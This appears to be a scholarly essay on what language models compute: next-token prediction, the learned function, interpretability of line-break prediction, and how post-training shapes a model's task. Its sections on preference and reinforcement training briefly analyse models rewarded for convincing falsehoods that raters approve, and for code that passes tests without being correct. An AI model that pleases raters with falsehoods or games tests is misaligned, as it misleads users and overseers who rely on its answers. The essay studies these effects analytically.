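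Some results fit the theory less well. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in C4, yet GPT-4 did worse on it than on shifts of 1 and 3. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training text may contain a different mix of documents than C4 does. This is plausible, but it is hard to test a theory about training data that only the developer can see. Claude 3 decoded some rare shifts well, although its accuracy still spiked at 13. As the researchers had predicted, the probability of the input made little difference on most tasks. The exception was recalling the birthdays of public figures, which a model cannot work out unless the person's name appeared in its training data.

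GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 correctly spelled more than 99% of 1,000 single-token words, so they had the letter information they needed for ciphers, even though they receive text as tokens rather than individual letters. This counts against the objection that tokenization explains their trouble with ciphers. The researchers claim only that some cases are harder for a model than others, not that any are impossible, and they acknowledge that step-by-step prompting can raise accuracy considerably.

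### How much of the effect remained in later models

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was a good test of how far different training could remove the effect, because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to reason at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the earlier study with o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*.

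o1's accuracy was much higher than GPT-4's, but it still depended on how probable the answer was. o1 decoded 92% of rot-13 messages when the answers were in the most probable group and 47% when they were in the least probable group. That is a gap of 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning but disclosed how many tokens it took, and in all four tasks tested, o1 used more tokens when the answer was improbable.

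Task frequency still affected o1, but accuracy on the easier problems didn't show it, because o1 got nearly everything right on both the common and rare versions of each task. On a harder sorting task, which used only words beginning with "i", o1 did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It also decoded messages with a shift of 13 better than those with a shift of 12, provided the messages were not highly probable sentences. It used far more tokens to form acronyms from second letters than from first letters, although it got 99.9% of the second-letter acronyms right.

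Later studies mostly tested other questions, so their evidence on this one is less direct. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that changing the vocabulary of logic puzzles exposed errors, and attributed some failures to statements that rarely appear in word problems, such as two people switching their apples. But models also failed when a problem was merely long or when they had to count several words at once, and rarity would not explain those errors.

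*The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) tested models on tables of data before and after altering the data to contradict well-known facts, keeping the questions and reasoning steps the same. Models could often follow the altered table when a question required looking up a single cell. On the hardest questions, accuracy fell from 77% to 58% for GPT-5.4-Mini and from 66% to 55% for Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller open model. We would expect these results from the Bayesian argument if a familiar fact has a high prior and a long chain of reasoning makes the evidence from the table less certain. We would also expect them if models sometimes answered from memory instead of using the table, and we can't distinguish between these explanations from accuracy alone.

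All these comparisons use tasks that happen to be common or rare, and common tasks may differ from rare ones in other ways. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) avoids this problem by inserting two artificial tasks into pretraining text at chosen rates and training models of several sizes on the mixtures. One of the tasks was modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number. Larger models learned the tasks at low frequencies where smaller ones did not. Frequency therefore affects what a model learns, but a larger model can learn a task that appears less often. We should expect any particular rare task to stop causing trouble as models grow, so researchers will have to test rarer tasks to find the effect.

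In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) tried to measure models' priors over ciphers more directly. They gave three small models strings of random letters and asked which shift had produced them. Random letters contain no evidence about the shift, so an unbiased solver would give each of the 26 options a probability of about 4%, but none of the models did. Google's two Gemma models favoured small shifts, and the larger one put much of its probability around a single shift, possibly because of Caesar's cipher. Meta's Llama model spread its probability more widely and gave more of it to large shifts. These preferences clearly do not come from the input, but the experiment is less informative about their source, since a general bias towards small numbers would produce much the same Gemma results.

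### What probability effects can establish

The effects are good evidence that pretraining still influences how models do other tasks, but weaker evidence that what the models compute is next-token prediction.

Training objectives other than next-token prediction would have similar effects. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system that models the distribution of text should be sensitive to the probability of a sentence, and that any system that learns statistically should do better on tasks it has seen more often. RoBERTa, the model the team used to make its improbable sentences, learned by filling in blanks in the middle of a text rather than by predicting what comes next. We would expect it to favour "own" over "owl" as well. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that models learned from the statistics of text than that they learned from next-token prediction in particular.

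The account also has trouble keeping to one standard of success. Besides the training objective, Ku and colleagues recommend comparing models with the axioms of probability theory. For any two events A and B, a coherent set of estimates satisfies

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

GPT-4's estimates depart systematically from this and similar identities, in a pattern that resembles the one psychologists find in people. Ku and colleagues treat the departures as deviations from an ideal solution. The axioms are the ideal for someone who wants coherent estimates, but the ideal for a predictor of human text is the distribution of human text. If people write down incoherent estimates, a model lowers its loss by assigning probability to them. A departure may therefore be an error by the first standard and a success by the second, and knowing the training objective isn't enough to decide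 which standard to apply.

Marr would also have asked why the computation is appropriate. A cash register adds because addition meets the requirements of a fair bill. Pretraining explains how a network came to predict well, but not what prediction is good for. Pachocki comes closer to an answer by arguing that most other techniques in modern AI harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor. That is a reason for developers to train predictors, but it comes from what people will later do with them rather than from the objective.

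Kelly's *Beyond Pattern Matching* objects more generally that the objective constrains the system but does not describe it. Kelly compares describing a model by its training objective to describing a river as gravity acting on water, which is true but does not explain the river's shape. Kelly still accepts next-token prediction as the computational-level description and thinks the missing account belongs one level down, among the model's representations and algorithms. This seems to concede too much. The brainstem circuit that keeps the eyes steady computes a leaky integral, although a perfect integral would work better. Similarly, the loss specifies the function a perfect predictor would compute, but a trained model assigns probabilities that differ from the true ones. The computational-level description is therefore incomplete too.

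### Which objective counts

So far "the objective" has meant the pretraining loss, but developers then train their models on demonstrations, preferences and checked answers. When McCoy and colleagues wrote about GPT-4, they set these later stages aside because pretraining is much longer and therefore probably shapes a model more. They called this a conjecture, and after studying o1 they concluded that a complete analysis must consider every kind of optimisation a system has undergone.

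The length of a training stage is a weak guide to its importance. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much difference such methods make by comparing reasoning models from different dates whose weights anyone can download and whose base models predict text equally well. Their scores on a broad index of capabilities rose 52% as fast as those of the best open reasoning models, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. The scores would not have risen if pretraining loss were all that mattered. This suggests that around half of recent progress in open models has come from something other than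 better prediction, though Ivanov is unsure whether the figure holds for the leading closed models.

Later training need not erase the earlier objective. Common versions of reinforcement learning from human feedback give the model a reward r for each reply and subtract a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. The penalty is a constant β multiplied by the same kind of divergence that appears in the pretraining loss. The best possible solution is then

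Q_new(reply | prompt) ∝ Q_old(reply | prompt) × exp(r / β)

The old model's probabilities now act as the prior. The old model gave the correct decoding, "chanted", a probability of 9%. If a correct reply earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0 and β is 0.25, the odds of the correct reply increase by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, and its probability rises to 84%. Where the correct decoding was already the natural sentence, its probability stays at almost 100%. The new objective therefore removes most of the gap, which is broadly what happened with task frequency between GPT-4 and o1. OpenAI has not published the details of o1's training, so this only illustrates how two objectives can combine. Some developers leave out the penalty. The best solution then depends only on the reward, although training still starts from the pretrained weights.

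Adding a reward also changes what the model's probabilities mean. Suppose a base model gives a 30% probability that the answer comes immediately after "What is 347 × 28?" That estimate can be right or wrong, because there are documents to compare it with. If a developer then rewards the model for every reply of 9,716, the probability will move towards 100%, regardless of what proportion of worksheets print the answer. The network still outputs a probability for every possible next token, but those probabilities no longer have to be predictions of any existing text.

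## The learned function as the answer: what the weights compute

On this view, a language model computes the mapping from text to probabilities that its finished weights produce. Even if those probabilities don't predict any existing text, the weights still produce them, and we can describe them without first deciding what they are for. The training objective only explains how the model came to have that mapping.

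### The map and the loop

Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, define a large language model as a map of this kind. Let K be the number of tokens in the vocabulary and C the context length, which is the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once. A set of weights w then fixes a function

f_w(x₁, …, xₜ) = (p₁, …, p_K), for every t from 1 to C

Here x₁, …, xₜ are the tokens so far and pᵢ is the probability that token i comes next, so the K probabilities add up to 1. Soatto and colleagues use the logarithms of the probabilities and pad short texts with blanks, but this makes no difference here. The learned function is f_w, where w is the model's weights at the end of training.

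A toy model with a vocabulary of four words and a context length of three has 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 possible inputs, so we could print its learned function on a page or two. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible inputs of exactly 20 tokens, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰).

The learned function covers a single forward pass, not the loop that produces a whole reply. The same function can therefore yield many different replies, depending on the temperature and when the loop stops.

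Suppose a model answers "What is 347 × 28?" by writing 2,776, then 6,940, then 9,716. Repeated application of f_w has multiplied the two numbers, but perhaps no single application could have. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, accordingly defines the function a predictor computes as its output after a fixed number of applications, ignoring the tokens in between.

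A linear predictor can only add up weighted inputs and check whether the total reaches a threshold. A classic result shows that no such predictor can tell in one step whether exactly one of two bits, a and b, is 1, but a predictor with two rounds can. It first writes a token m, which is 1 if a + b is at least 2 and 0 otherwise. It then writes 1 if a + b − 2m is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. If both bits are 1, m is 1, so the total is 0 and the output is 0. If only one bit is 1, m is 0, so the total is 1 and the output is 1.

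Applying the function repeatedly also takes the model away from its pretraining conditions. The preceding tokens always came from a document in pretraining, but in use, more and more of them come from the model itself. If it writes 2,767 instead of 2,776, its next input contains an error that may never have occurred in the training text. The learned function still gives probabilities for that input, but if the input is new, the loss was never computed on them.

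### Different functions with the same loss

The loss compares a function with a finite body of text. If two functions agree on that text, they have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere. The philosopher Saul Kripke invented an example in 1982 that makes the gap easy to see. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, Kripke defined an operation called quaddition, or "quus", which works like this:

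x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Suppose we train a network on every sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 56. Plus and quus give the same answer to all 3,249 (57 × 57) of these sums, so a network that adds and a network that quadds can have the same loss. At 68 + 57, the first network answers 125 and the second answers 5. Adding larger sums to the training data would rule out this version of quus, but another version would always depart from addition just beyond the largest sum in the data.

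Kripke raised a more radical problem than a shortage of data. In his book, a sceptic asks someone who has never dealt with numbers above 56 how they can be sure that they meant plus, rather than quus, when they used "plus" in the past. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic grants the person a perfect memory and access to every relevant fact about their mind and behaviour, but still argues that none of these facts determines which they meant. To separate the loss from the learned function, we need only the weaker point that many functions fit the same finite data.

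Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, tested models on sums longer than those in their training data. Every model was nearly perfect at the lengths it had trained on, but accuracy collapsed beyond them. They also examined six remedies from earlier work, many of which extended the range, but none removed the sudden drop. Barman and colleagues argue that a model that had learned the rule for addition would get worse gradually, since a longer sum uses the same rule. A low loss on short sums did not determine what these networks would do with long ones, though they probably don't follow anything as tidy as quus.

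The loss permits many functions, so it doesn't by itself explain why networks generalise. One explanation is that a network's architecture makes some functions much easier to find than others. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, defend a version of this idea called the volume hypothesis. They think many more settings of the weights produce simple functions than complicated ones, and training mostly finds functions in proportion to how many settings produce them. *Neural Redshift* (2024) similarly argues that random weights tend to produce simple functions, so a random network that fits the training data will usually do well on new data too.

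Gradient descent itself probably also influences which function a network learns. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) found that networks trained by gradient methods generalised better than random networks that fit the data equally well, though this advantage generally shrank as the data grew. On either account, the formula for the loss doesn't fully explain why a network learns plus rather than quus.

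Malach proved that for any function a computer can calculate efficiently, there is some text that would train even a linear next-token predictor to approximate it well. The next-token objective therefore rules out little. The proof builds the function from simple threshold steps like those in the two-bit example, with one token for each step. The training text has to spell out these steps, which may make it very long.

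To test the idea, Malach trained a simple network only to predict the next token in worked multiplications of four-digit numbers. The network had no attention, the mechanism transformers use to combine information from different positions in a text. It got 96.9% of 1,000 new problems exactly right, while GPT-4 had scored 5.3% on the same kind of problem in an earlier study. Quus is easy to calculate too, so some other text would train a predictor to compute it.

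The training objective is more informative when we also know the training text. McCoy and colleagues correctly predicted many of GPT-4's errors from the objective and estimates of what is common on the web. But "it predicts the next token" is equally true of networks that multiply, quadd or write children's stories.

### What the weights settle and what they leave open

After training, there is a fact about how the network responds to 68 + 57. If it gives 125 a probability of 0.98, it does not compute quus, which gives 5 for those numbers. In principle, we could run the network on every text up to its context length and record its output for each, so the weights determine every output.

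The weights determine outputs only for texts that fit in the context window. If a network correctly answers every sum short enough to fit, its behaviour matches addition, but it also matches a function that agrees with addition on those sums and gives 5 for all longer ones. Kripke made the same point about people, who can do only a finite number of sums in a lifetime.

The weights also don't determine which outputs are mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a speaker who answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. If the function someone means is simply the one their answers follow, then this speaker is correctly following some other rule, and we can't say, as we would like to, that they are adding and getting it wrong. Similarly, if a model reliably gives 9,616 for 347 × 28, then it has computed its learned function correctly, even though the product is 9,716.

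Kripke argued that a machine's physical make-up does not determine which function it computes. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, reconstructs the argument from a lecture Kripke gave in 1984. Burgess imagines an operation called nultiplication, which gives the same results as multiplication up to some enormous number and zero after that. A calculator that returns zero for a huge product is malfunctioning if it is supposed to multiply, but working properly if it is supposed to nultiply. We normally decide which it is supposed to do by asking what its designers intended, but we could not do this for a device that fell from the sky.

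Stabler (1987) replied in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* that the usual account of what it takes for a physical system to compute a function needs only a minor addition to avoid Kripke's criticism. For language models, part of the problem is easy to solve. The weights are a stored list of numbers, and together with the software they specify what the hardware should output. If a faulty chip changes the model's answer from 9,716 to 9,616, we can say that the hardware has failed to compute f_w without knowing any arithmetic. But if the chip works and the weights lead to 9,616, we can call the answer wrong only by comparing it with something else, such as the rules of multiplication. The model's designers never specified f_w, so they do not provide a standard of correctness in the way that a calculator's designers do.

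### The argument from identical networks

The main argument for the learned function is that it describes the network as it is now. We can set it out in steps:

1. What a system computes depends on what it does with its inputs, including inputs it could receive but never has.
2. What a network does with an input depends on its current weights and the program that runs them. Past training affects the output only through the weights.
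3. So if two networks have the same weights and run on the same program, they compute the same function, whatever their histories.
4. The training objective belongs to a network's history, and two networks with the same weights could have had different objectives, or one of them could have had none.
5. So the objective is not part of what a network computes. What identical networks have in common is the learned function.

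Copying suggests that what a model computes depends on its weights, not on how they were produced. A company that runs a chatbot loads the same weights onto many computers. None of the copies went through training, but they compute whatever the original computes. Someone who thinks history matters can reply that the copies inherit the original's history, so it helps to consider weights with a different origin.

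Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains a public challenge to build the smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Entrants can train the weights with any general-purpose method or work them out by hand. The smallest trained entry has 62 parameters, the smallest hand-coded one has 10, and both answered every test sum correctly. These two networks have different weights, but if a mathematician worked out the trained entry's 62 values on paper and typed them into the same architecture, the new network would add in exactly the same way, even though no training objective had shaped it.

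A trained model's weights could in principle arise by chance, though this will never happen. Training starts from random weights, and Scherlis and Belrose estimated that a random draw has about a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of behaving almost exactly like the trained version of Pythia 31M, a small language model. Suppose a draw matched every trained weight exactly. The resulting network would respond to every prompt with the same probabilities as Pythia and go through the same internal steps to produce them. Nothing would have selected it for predicting text well, but it would be strange to conclude that it computes nothing, or that it computes something different from Pythia.

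For very simple tasks, researchers have found networks by drawing weights at random until one fits the training data. Scherlis and Belrose describe this method, called Guess & Check. The check acts as an objective because it discards networks with a high loss, so the result isn't due to chance alone.

The step most open to challenge is the claim that a system's own behaviour determines what it computes. Shagrir's electrical gate computed OR or AND depending on whether a high or a low voltage stood for "true". A language model raises the same issue, because its weights operate on numbered tokens and a separate list specifies which piece of text each number stands for. If we swapped the entries for "7" and "8" in that list, the same weights would compute a different function from text to probabilities. The weights therefore determine a function over text only in combination with the list. But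 the list is part of how somebody uses the network now, so the argument can include it without appealing to the training objective.

The argument gives a good answer to Marr's question about what a system computes, but a much weaker answer to the question of why, or what the system is for. Burgess points out that "function" can mean either an activity or a purpose. Pythia and its accidental twin have the same activity, but only Pythia has developers who wanted something from it.

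### Why a table of outputs is not enough

The complete table for f_w would list the model's response to every prompt, but it would not explain why any response was appropriate. Marr could explain why a cash register adds by pointing out what shoppers expect of a fair bill, whereas the table only pairs inputs with outputs. We also could not tell from the table which outputs are mistakes.

The table would also be too large to store or read, so we would have to run the model to find out what an entry contains. We would then be observing the model's behaviour rather than predicting it. If the learned function is just this table, it fails most of the tests for a computational-level account.

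Defenders can reply that a function can be described without listing its values. For example, "it adds" covers all 3,249 sums of two numbers below 57, and every other sum. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, look for similarly short descriptions of what language models have learned. If they succeed, the learned function could be a useful answer even though nobody will ever list all its values.

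### How Claude predicts a line break

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a description of this kind for one small part of a learned function. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed maximum width. The model receives tokens without their character counts. To predict a line break, it has to track the current line's length, work out the maximum width from earlier lines and determine whether the next word will fit.

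In the main example, the maximum width is 50 characters. The current line has 42, and the next word, "aluminum", would bring it to 52 with its space and full stop, so the text should break before it. The team also wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku was predicting breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

The researchers broke the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that tend to appear in particular circumstances. They then traced which features strengthened or weakened others as the model produced its prediction. Ten features tracked the number of characters in the line so far. Each was active over a range of lengths, such as 35 to 55 characters, and the ranges overlapped.

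These features were pieces of a simpler pattern. The team averaged the model's internal state at each line length from 1 to 150. Plotted as points in a high-dimensional space, these averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among them. The model represents the maximum width along a similar curve. Parts of the network called attention heads compare the two by rotating one curve so that each line length lines up with a slightly larger width. A strong match means that the line is nearly full. A single head would not distinguish 5 characters left from 17, but several heads with different offsets can do so together.

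The model then combines the remaining space with the length of the word it is about to produce. It represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. When the researchers tested such a boundary on real text, it ranked a true line break above a position without one 91% of the time.

A pattern inside a network may have no effect on what the network does, so the team tested the patterns they had found by changing them. Removing the six dimensions that represent the line length made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, replacing the model's representation of 42 characters with its representation of other lengths changed whether the model broke the line.

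The researchers also predicted a mistake the model would make. Some of the heads that normally look back to the previous line break also respond to "@@", which in records of code changes marks a place where it can make sense to restart the count. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" example, without changing the length of the line, disrupted the model's prediction of a line break, which had a probability of 0.79 before the change. Of the 180 character pairs the researchers then tried, most had only a moderate effect, and the few that seriously disrupted the prediction mostly looked like pieces of code. Someone who knew only that Haiku had learned to predict text would have had little reason to expect "@@" to have this effect.

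Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* uses the line-break study to argue that prediction shaped these models but does not describe how they work inside. A line break is a token, so Haiku is literally predicting the next token, yet it does so with curves and rotations that nobody specified. This is a good objection to the view that we can learn how a model works from its training objective. But Marr would have placed the curves and rotations at the level of representation and algorithm, and they are compatible with a more abstract description. Finding gears in an old cash register, similarly, would not show that it does something other than add. At the computational level, the study's result is a simpler rule, that Haiku breaks the line when the next word is longer than the space left.

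Even this rule is incomplete. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how Haiku combines evidence about the width from several earlier lines, or how it handles words made of several tokens. They also had to know roughly what they were looking for, and they describe their geometric analysis as proof that such descriptions exist, not as a method for finding them. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (Sinii and Balagansky, 2026) looked for the same behaviour in open-weight models and found that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks. Researchers may therefore have to repeat much of the work for each model, and predicting line breaks is a tiny part of what a language model does.

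Still, unlike a table, the rule covers a huge number of inputs and explains why the output is appropriate, since people who wrap text start a new line when a word won't fit. That explanation depends on how people lay out text, which we could not read off the weights. Whether a head makes a mistake by restarting its count at "@@" also depends on more than the weights. Restarting is helpful in a record of code changes and unhelpful in ordinary prose, although the weights are the same in both.

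## The task as the answer: what developers and users want done

To explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku was right to break the line before "aluminum", we had to know what people want when they wrap text. Another possible answer is that a language model computes what people want from it, such as answers to questions, working programs and sensible advice. On this view, a model that receives "What is 347 × 28?" multiplies for the same reason that a cash register adds, because somebody needs the result.

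The task explains why an output is appropriate, and by that standard 9,616 is an error even if the weights lead to it. But people can use a thing for a task that isn't its function, such as holding a door open with a brick, so the difficulty is showing that the task belongs to the model and not just to its user.

### Shanahan's engineering fact

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan (2022) calls it "an engineering fact" that next-token prediction is what a language model does. In his view, someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are most likely to come next, given the statistics of public text, and "Neil Armstrong" is a good reply to that question. A prompt about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring gets "the Shire" in the same way. It matters to users that the first reply is true of the real world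 and the second only of Tolkien's novels, but Shanahan thinks this makes no difference to what the model does.

Usually the same reply does the task and correctly predicts what people would write. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes a case where the two conflict. Suppose that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and, for a while, hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw" correctly predicts what people write but fails to name the capital.

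Shanahan's claim applies to what he calls the bare-bones model, the network and its weights. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he denies that chatbots are "just" next-token predictors. He would now say that many tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction, not "reduced to" it, as he originally wrote. The bare model does nothing until a program runs it in a loop, whereas a chatbot is a larger system with behaviour of its own. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) says that using tools changes the system but leaves the predictor unchanged.

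Part of the disagreement disappears if one side is describing the network and the other the product. But Shanahan also made a claim about the network, arguing in 2022 that post-training leaves a model of human text that is only "slightly skewed".

### Play-Doh and WD-40

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, ask why someone who wants to be hard-nosed should call a model a predictor and not a number cruncher, since the computer is only doing arithmetic on arrays of numbers. They think calling it a number cruncher would be a mistake because training adjusted those numbers to predict tokens. By the same reasoning, optimising a predictor for something else could make it more than a predictor.

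Grzankowski and colleagues illustrate this with two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but children started playing with it. The manufacturer sold it as a toy, added colours and made moulds for it, and it is now a toy. WD-40 was a formula for displacing water from machine parts. Many people use it to loosen and lubricate things, but the company seems to have left the basic product largely unchanged. They conclude that WD-40 is still a water displacer, although it happens to lubricate well.

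They compare language models to Play-Doh because developers shape them through further training to answer questions, give advice and make jokes. They also think it matters in practice whether we call a model an adviser or a mere predictor, since we hold advisers to standards that we would not apply to predictors.

With Play-Doh, the customers' use, the maker's intention and the changes to the product all supported the same answer about what it was for. With language models, we can look at these separately.

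### A base model that translates

Suppose we give a base model the lines "sea → mer", "bread → pain" and "dog →", and it continues with "chien" without any change to its weights. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) says that in such cases the task changes because the context does, while the predictive machinery stays the same. The user seems to be using a tool built for prediction as a translator.

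Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, suggest that the model may really acquire a new function while the prompt lasts. They distinguish its proximate function, predicting the next token, from the ultimate functions it serves by doing so. They argue that learning can give a system an ultimate function, and that picking up a pattern from examples in a prompt is a kind of learning. If so, a wrong translation would be the model's own error, even though the standard for correctness lasts only as long as the prompt.

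We can test this suggestion by mixing up the examples. Given "sea → pain", "bread → mer", "dog → chat" and "cat →", the best continuation is "chien", because the examples swap the French words for "sea" and "bread" and give "dog" the word for "cat". But "chien" means "dog", so this is a mistranslation. The pattern in the prompt is translation only if the user supplies correct examples. An explicit request for accurate French would make accurate French more probable. Still, if documents that begin with such a request usually contained bad translations, the training objective would favour bad translations. The base model is therefore still predicting text, even when the user wants accurate French.

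Many current base models are less clear-cut. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes a late stage of base training that includes instructions and worked reasoning as well as web text. The developers tried several mixtures and compared the resulting models on mathematics, code and general questions. In one comparison, including the instructions and reasoning raised the average mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7 and the code score from 23.3 to 24.4. The model was still learning to predict text, but the developers chose that text to make the model better at tasks, which can't be seen from the formula for the loss.

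### An assistant that has to please raters

Williams explains how training on preferences could change a model's task. He draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that a behaviour succeeds when it has the kind of outcome that helped establish it. On this view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake, because the habit of snapping at small dark things became established by getting frogs food.

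Pretraining rewards probable text even when the text is false, so Williams concludes that a purely pretrained model has the task of producing probable text. People who rate a model's answers, however, can mark one down for being false. If Poland moved its capital, an assistant trained on such ratings would be making a mistake if it still answered "Warsaw". Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion, noting that developers often tell raters to favour truthful answers.

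But rewarding a model for pleasing raters differs from rewarding it for doing the task. Shanahan imagines a politician called Boris Frump, whom half the public adores and the other half despises. Given "Boris Frump is a", an untuned model might be equally likely to continue with praise or a crude insult. If the raters' instructions favour neutrality, the tuned model might continue with "a well-known politician". In Shanahan's view, we are now asking the model which words are most likely to follow, among those that users and raters would approve of.

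Raters can also approve of falsehoods. If most of them believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, training will encourage "Sydney" and discourage "Canberra". Williams could reply that approval is like the small dark shape that the frog detects, and truth is like the food, because raters usually approve of true answers. But a frog that swallows a plastic pellet that looks like a fly gets no nourishment, whereas a model that gives raters a convincing falsehood gets the full reward. Approval therefore explains what the model learns in every case, while truth helps to explain it only where raters can recognise the truth.

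Preference training is therefore good evidence that an assistant's task is to satisfy raters. It is also evidence that the task is to answer correctly, but only for questions whose answers raters can check, such as 347 × 28.

### An agent that has to pass tests

Automatic checks can take human opinion out of some of these judgements. The Olmo 3 developers used about 105,000 prompts in the reinforcement learning for their reasoning model, with different rewards for different kinds of prompt:

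| Kind of prompt | Number of prompts | What earns a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 30,186 | An answer that matches the reference answer |
| Instructions with checkable conditions | 30,186 | A reply that meets every condition |
| Code | 23,110 | A program that passes test cases |
| General chat | 21,387 | A good score from another language model, which sometimes has a reference answer to compare with |

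The mathematics reward comes very close to rewarding the task itself. As long as the reference answer is right, training encourages replies that give the correct answer, however persuasive a wrong reply may be.

A program can earn full reward without doing the task correctly, because it may pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tested. For some of the Olmo 3 coding problems, language models wrote both the solutions and the tests. The developers kept a problem if its solution passed more than 80% of the tests, then removed the tests that the solution had failed. If a removed test was correct and the solution was wrong, the remaining tests might miss the mistake.

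An agent that repairs software may take many steps before anyone runs the tests, and developers also care about how it works along the way. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) therefore adds scores from a model that judges the agent's work against a rubric of explicit criteria. Using these scores to choose training examples encouraged better working habits and improved results on the test set, so passing the tests evidently had not captured everything the developers wanted.

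*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that developers who can check an answer must still decide what to reward and by how much, since they may also care about style, consistency or length. For example, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes separate reasoning modes trained with different penalties for length, so a long but correct solution could earn a higher reward in one mode than in another.

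### Use, optimisation and intention

Intention alone does not seem enough to change a model's function. A company that relabelled an unchanged base model as a medical adviser would have mislabelled a predictor. Further optimisation is a more plausible way to change a model's function. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) suggests a simple version of this idea, in which the function of a model's weights depends on how they help minimise the training loss.

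The last stage of DeepSeek-V4's training is a problem for the simple version. DeepSeek used rewards to train more than ten specialist models, in areas such as mathematics and coding. It then combined their abilities in a single model by training that model to match their next-token probabilities, using the loss

loss = Σᵢ wᵢ D(Q ‖ Eᵢ)

Q stands for the final model's probabilities, Eᵢ for those of specialist i, and wᵢ for the weight the developers give that specialist. D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the mathematics specialist gives a high probability to 9,616 as the answer to 347 × 28, the final model lowers its loss by doing the same.

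This stage replaced one in which earlier DeepSeek models had received rewards directly. DeepSeek wanted DeepSeek-V4 to imitate the specialists because they were good at their tasks. If we defined a model's function as minimising its latest training loss, DeepSeek-V4's function would be to imitate other models, and we would leave out that reason. So optimisation seems to give a model a task when developers choose that optimisation because it improves performance on the task. This also fits Play-Doh, since the manufacturer added colours to make it a better toy.

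Ordinary use may matter more than Grzankowski and colleagues allow. Shea also counts outcomes that help keep a system in existence. If people keep buying WD-40 because it lubricates, lubrication helps explain why the company still makes it, even if the formula never changes. Similarly, a company might keep offering a base model because its customers translate with it, though a single customer's translation would not have this effect.

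Any account of this kind makes a model's function depend on its history, which Shanahan considers less important than the finished model. He imagines an astronomical number of raters who start with a network that produces random tokens. They reward the occasional meaningful fragment, then longer phrases, until the network is as capable as a conventionally trained model. If the two networks ended up with identical weights, they would have the same learned function, even though only one was trained to predict text and the other was shaped by raters' rewards.

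Grzankowski and colleagues can accept this, because two identical objects can have different purposes. The first Play-Doh sold as a toy, for example, was the same material the company had been selling as wallpaper cleaner. But redevelopment then explains what a model is for, and we still need the learned function to explain what the model does with a particular input.

### The gene's-eye view

Grzankowski and colleagues have another argument, about explanation rather than purpose. They compare "just next token" with the gene's-eye view of evolution, which the biologists George Williams and Richard Dawkins made famous. This view treats genes as the only units that natural selection acts on.

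They object that this view misses how genes work together. Some stretches of DNA, called selfish genetic elements, spread by making extra copies of themselves, even when the copies disrupt the rest of the genome. To understand how they spread, we have to consider selection among whole genomes as well as among the elements. The philosopher David Hull therefore distinguished replicators, which pass on copies of themselves, from interactors, such as organisms, whose interactions with their environment affect which replicators spread. Grzankowski and colleagues likewise think that next-token prediction explains how a model assembles its text, but that we also need to describe how the sentences and paragraphs are organised.

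They give the example of one model that answers questions about baseball and another that gives baking advice. Both predict the next token, so next-token prediction doesn't explain why the baseball model can name who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but is bad at describing how to whisk an egg.

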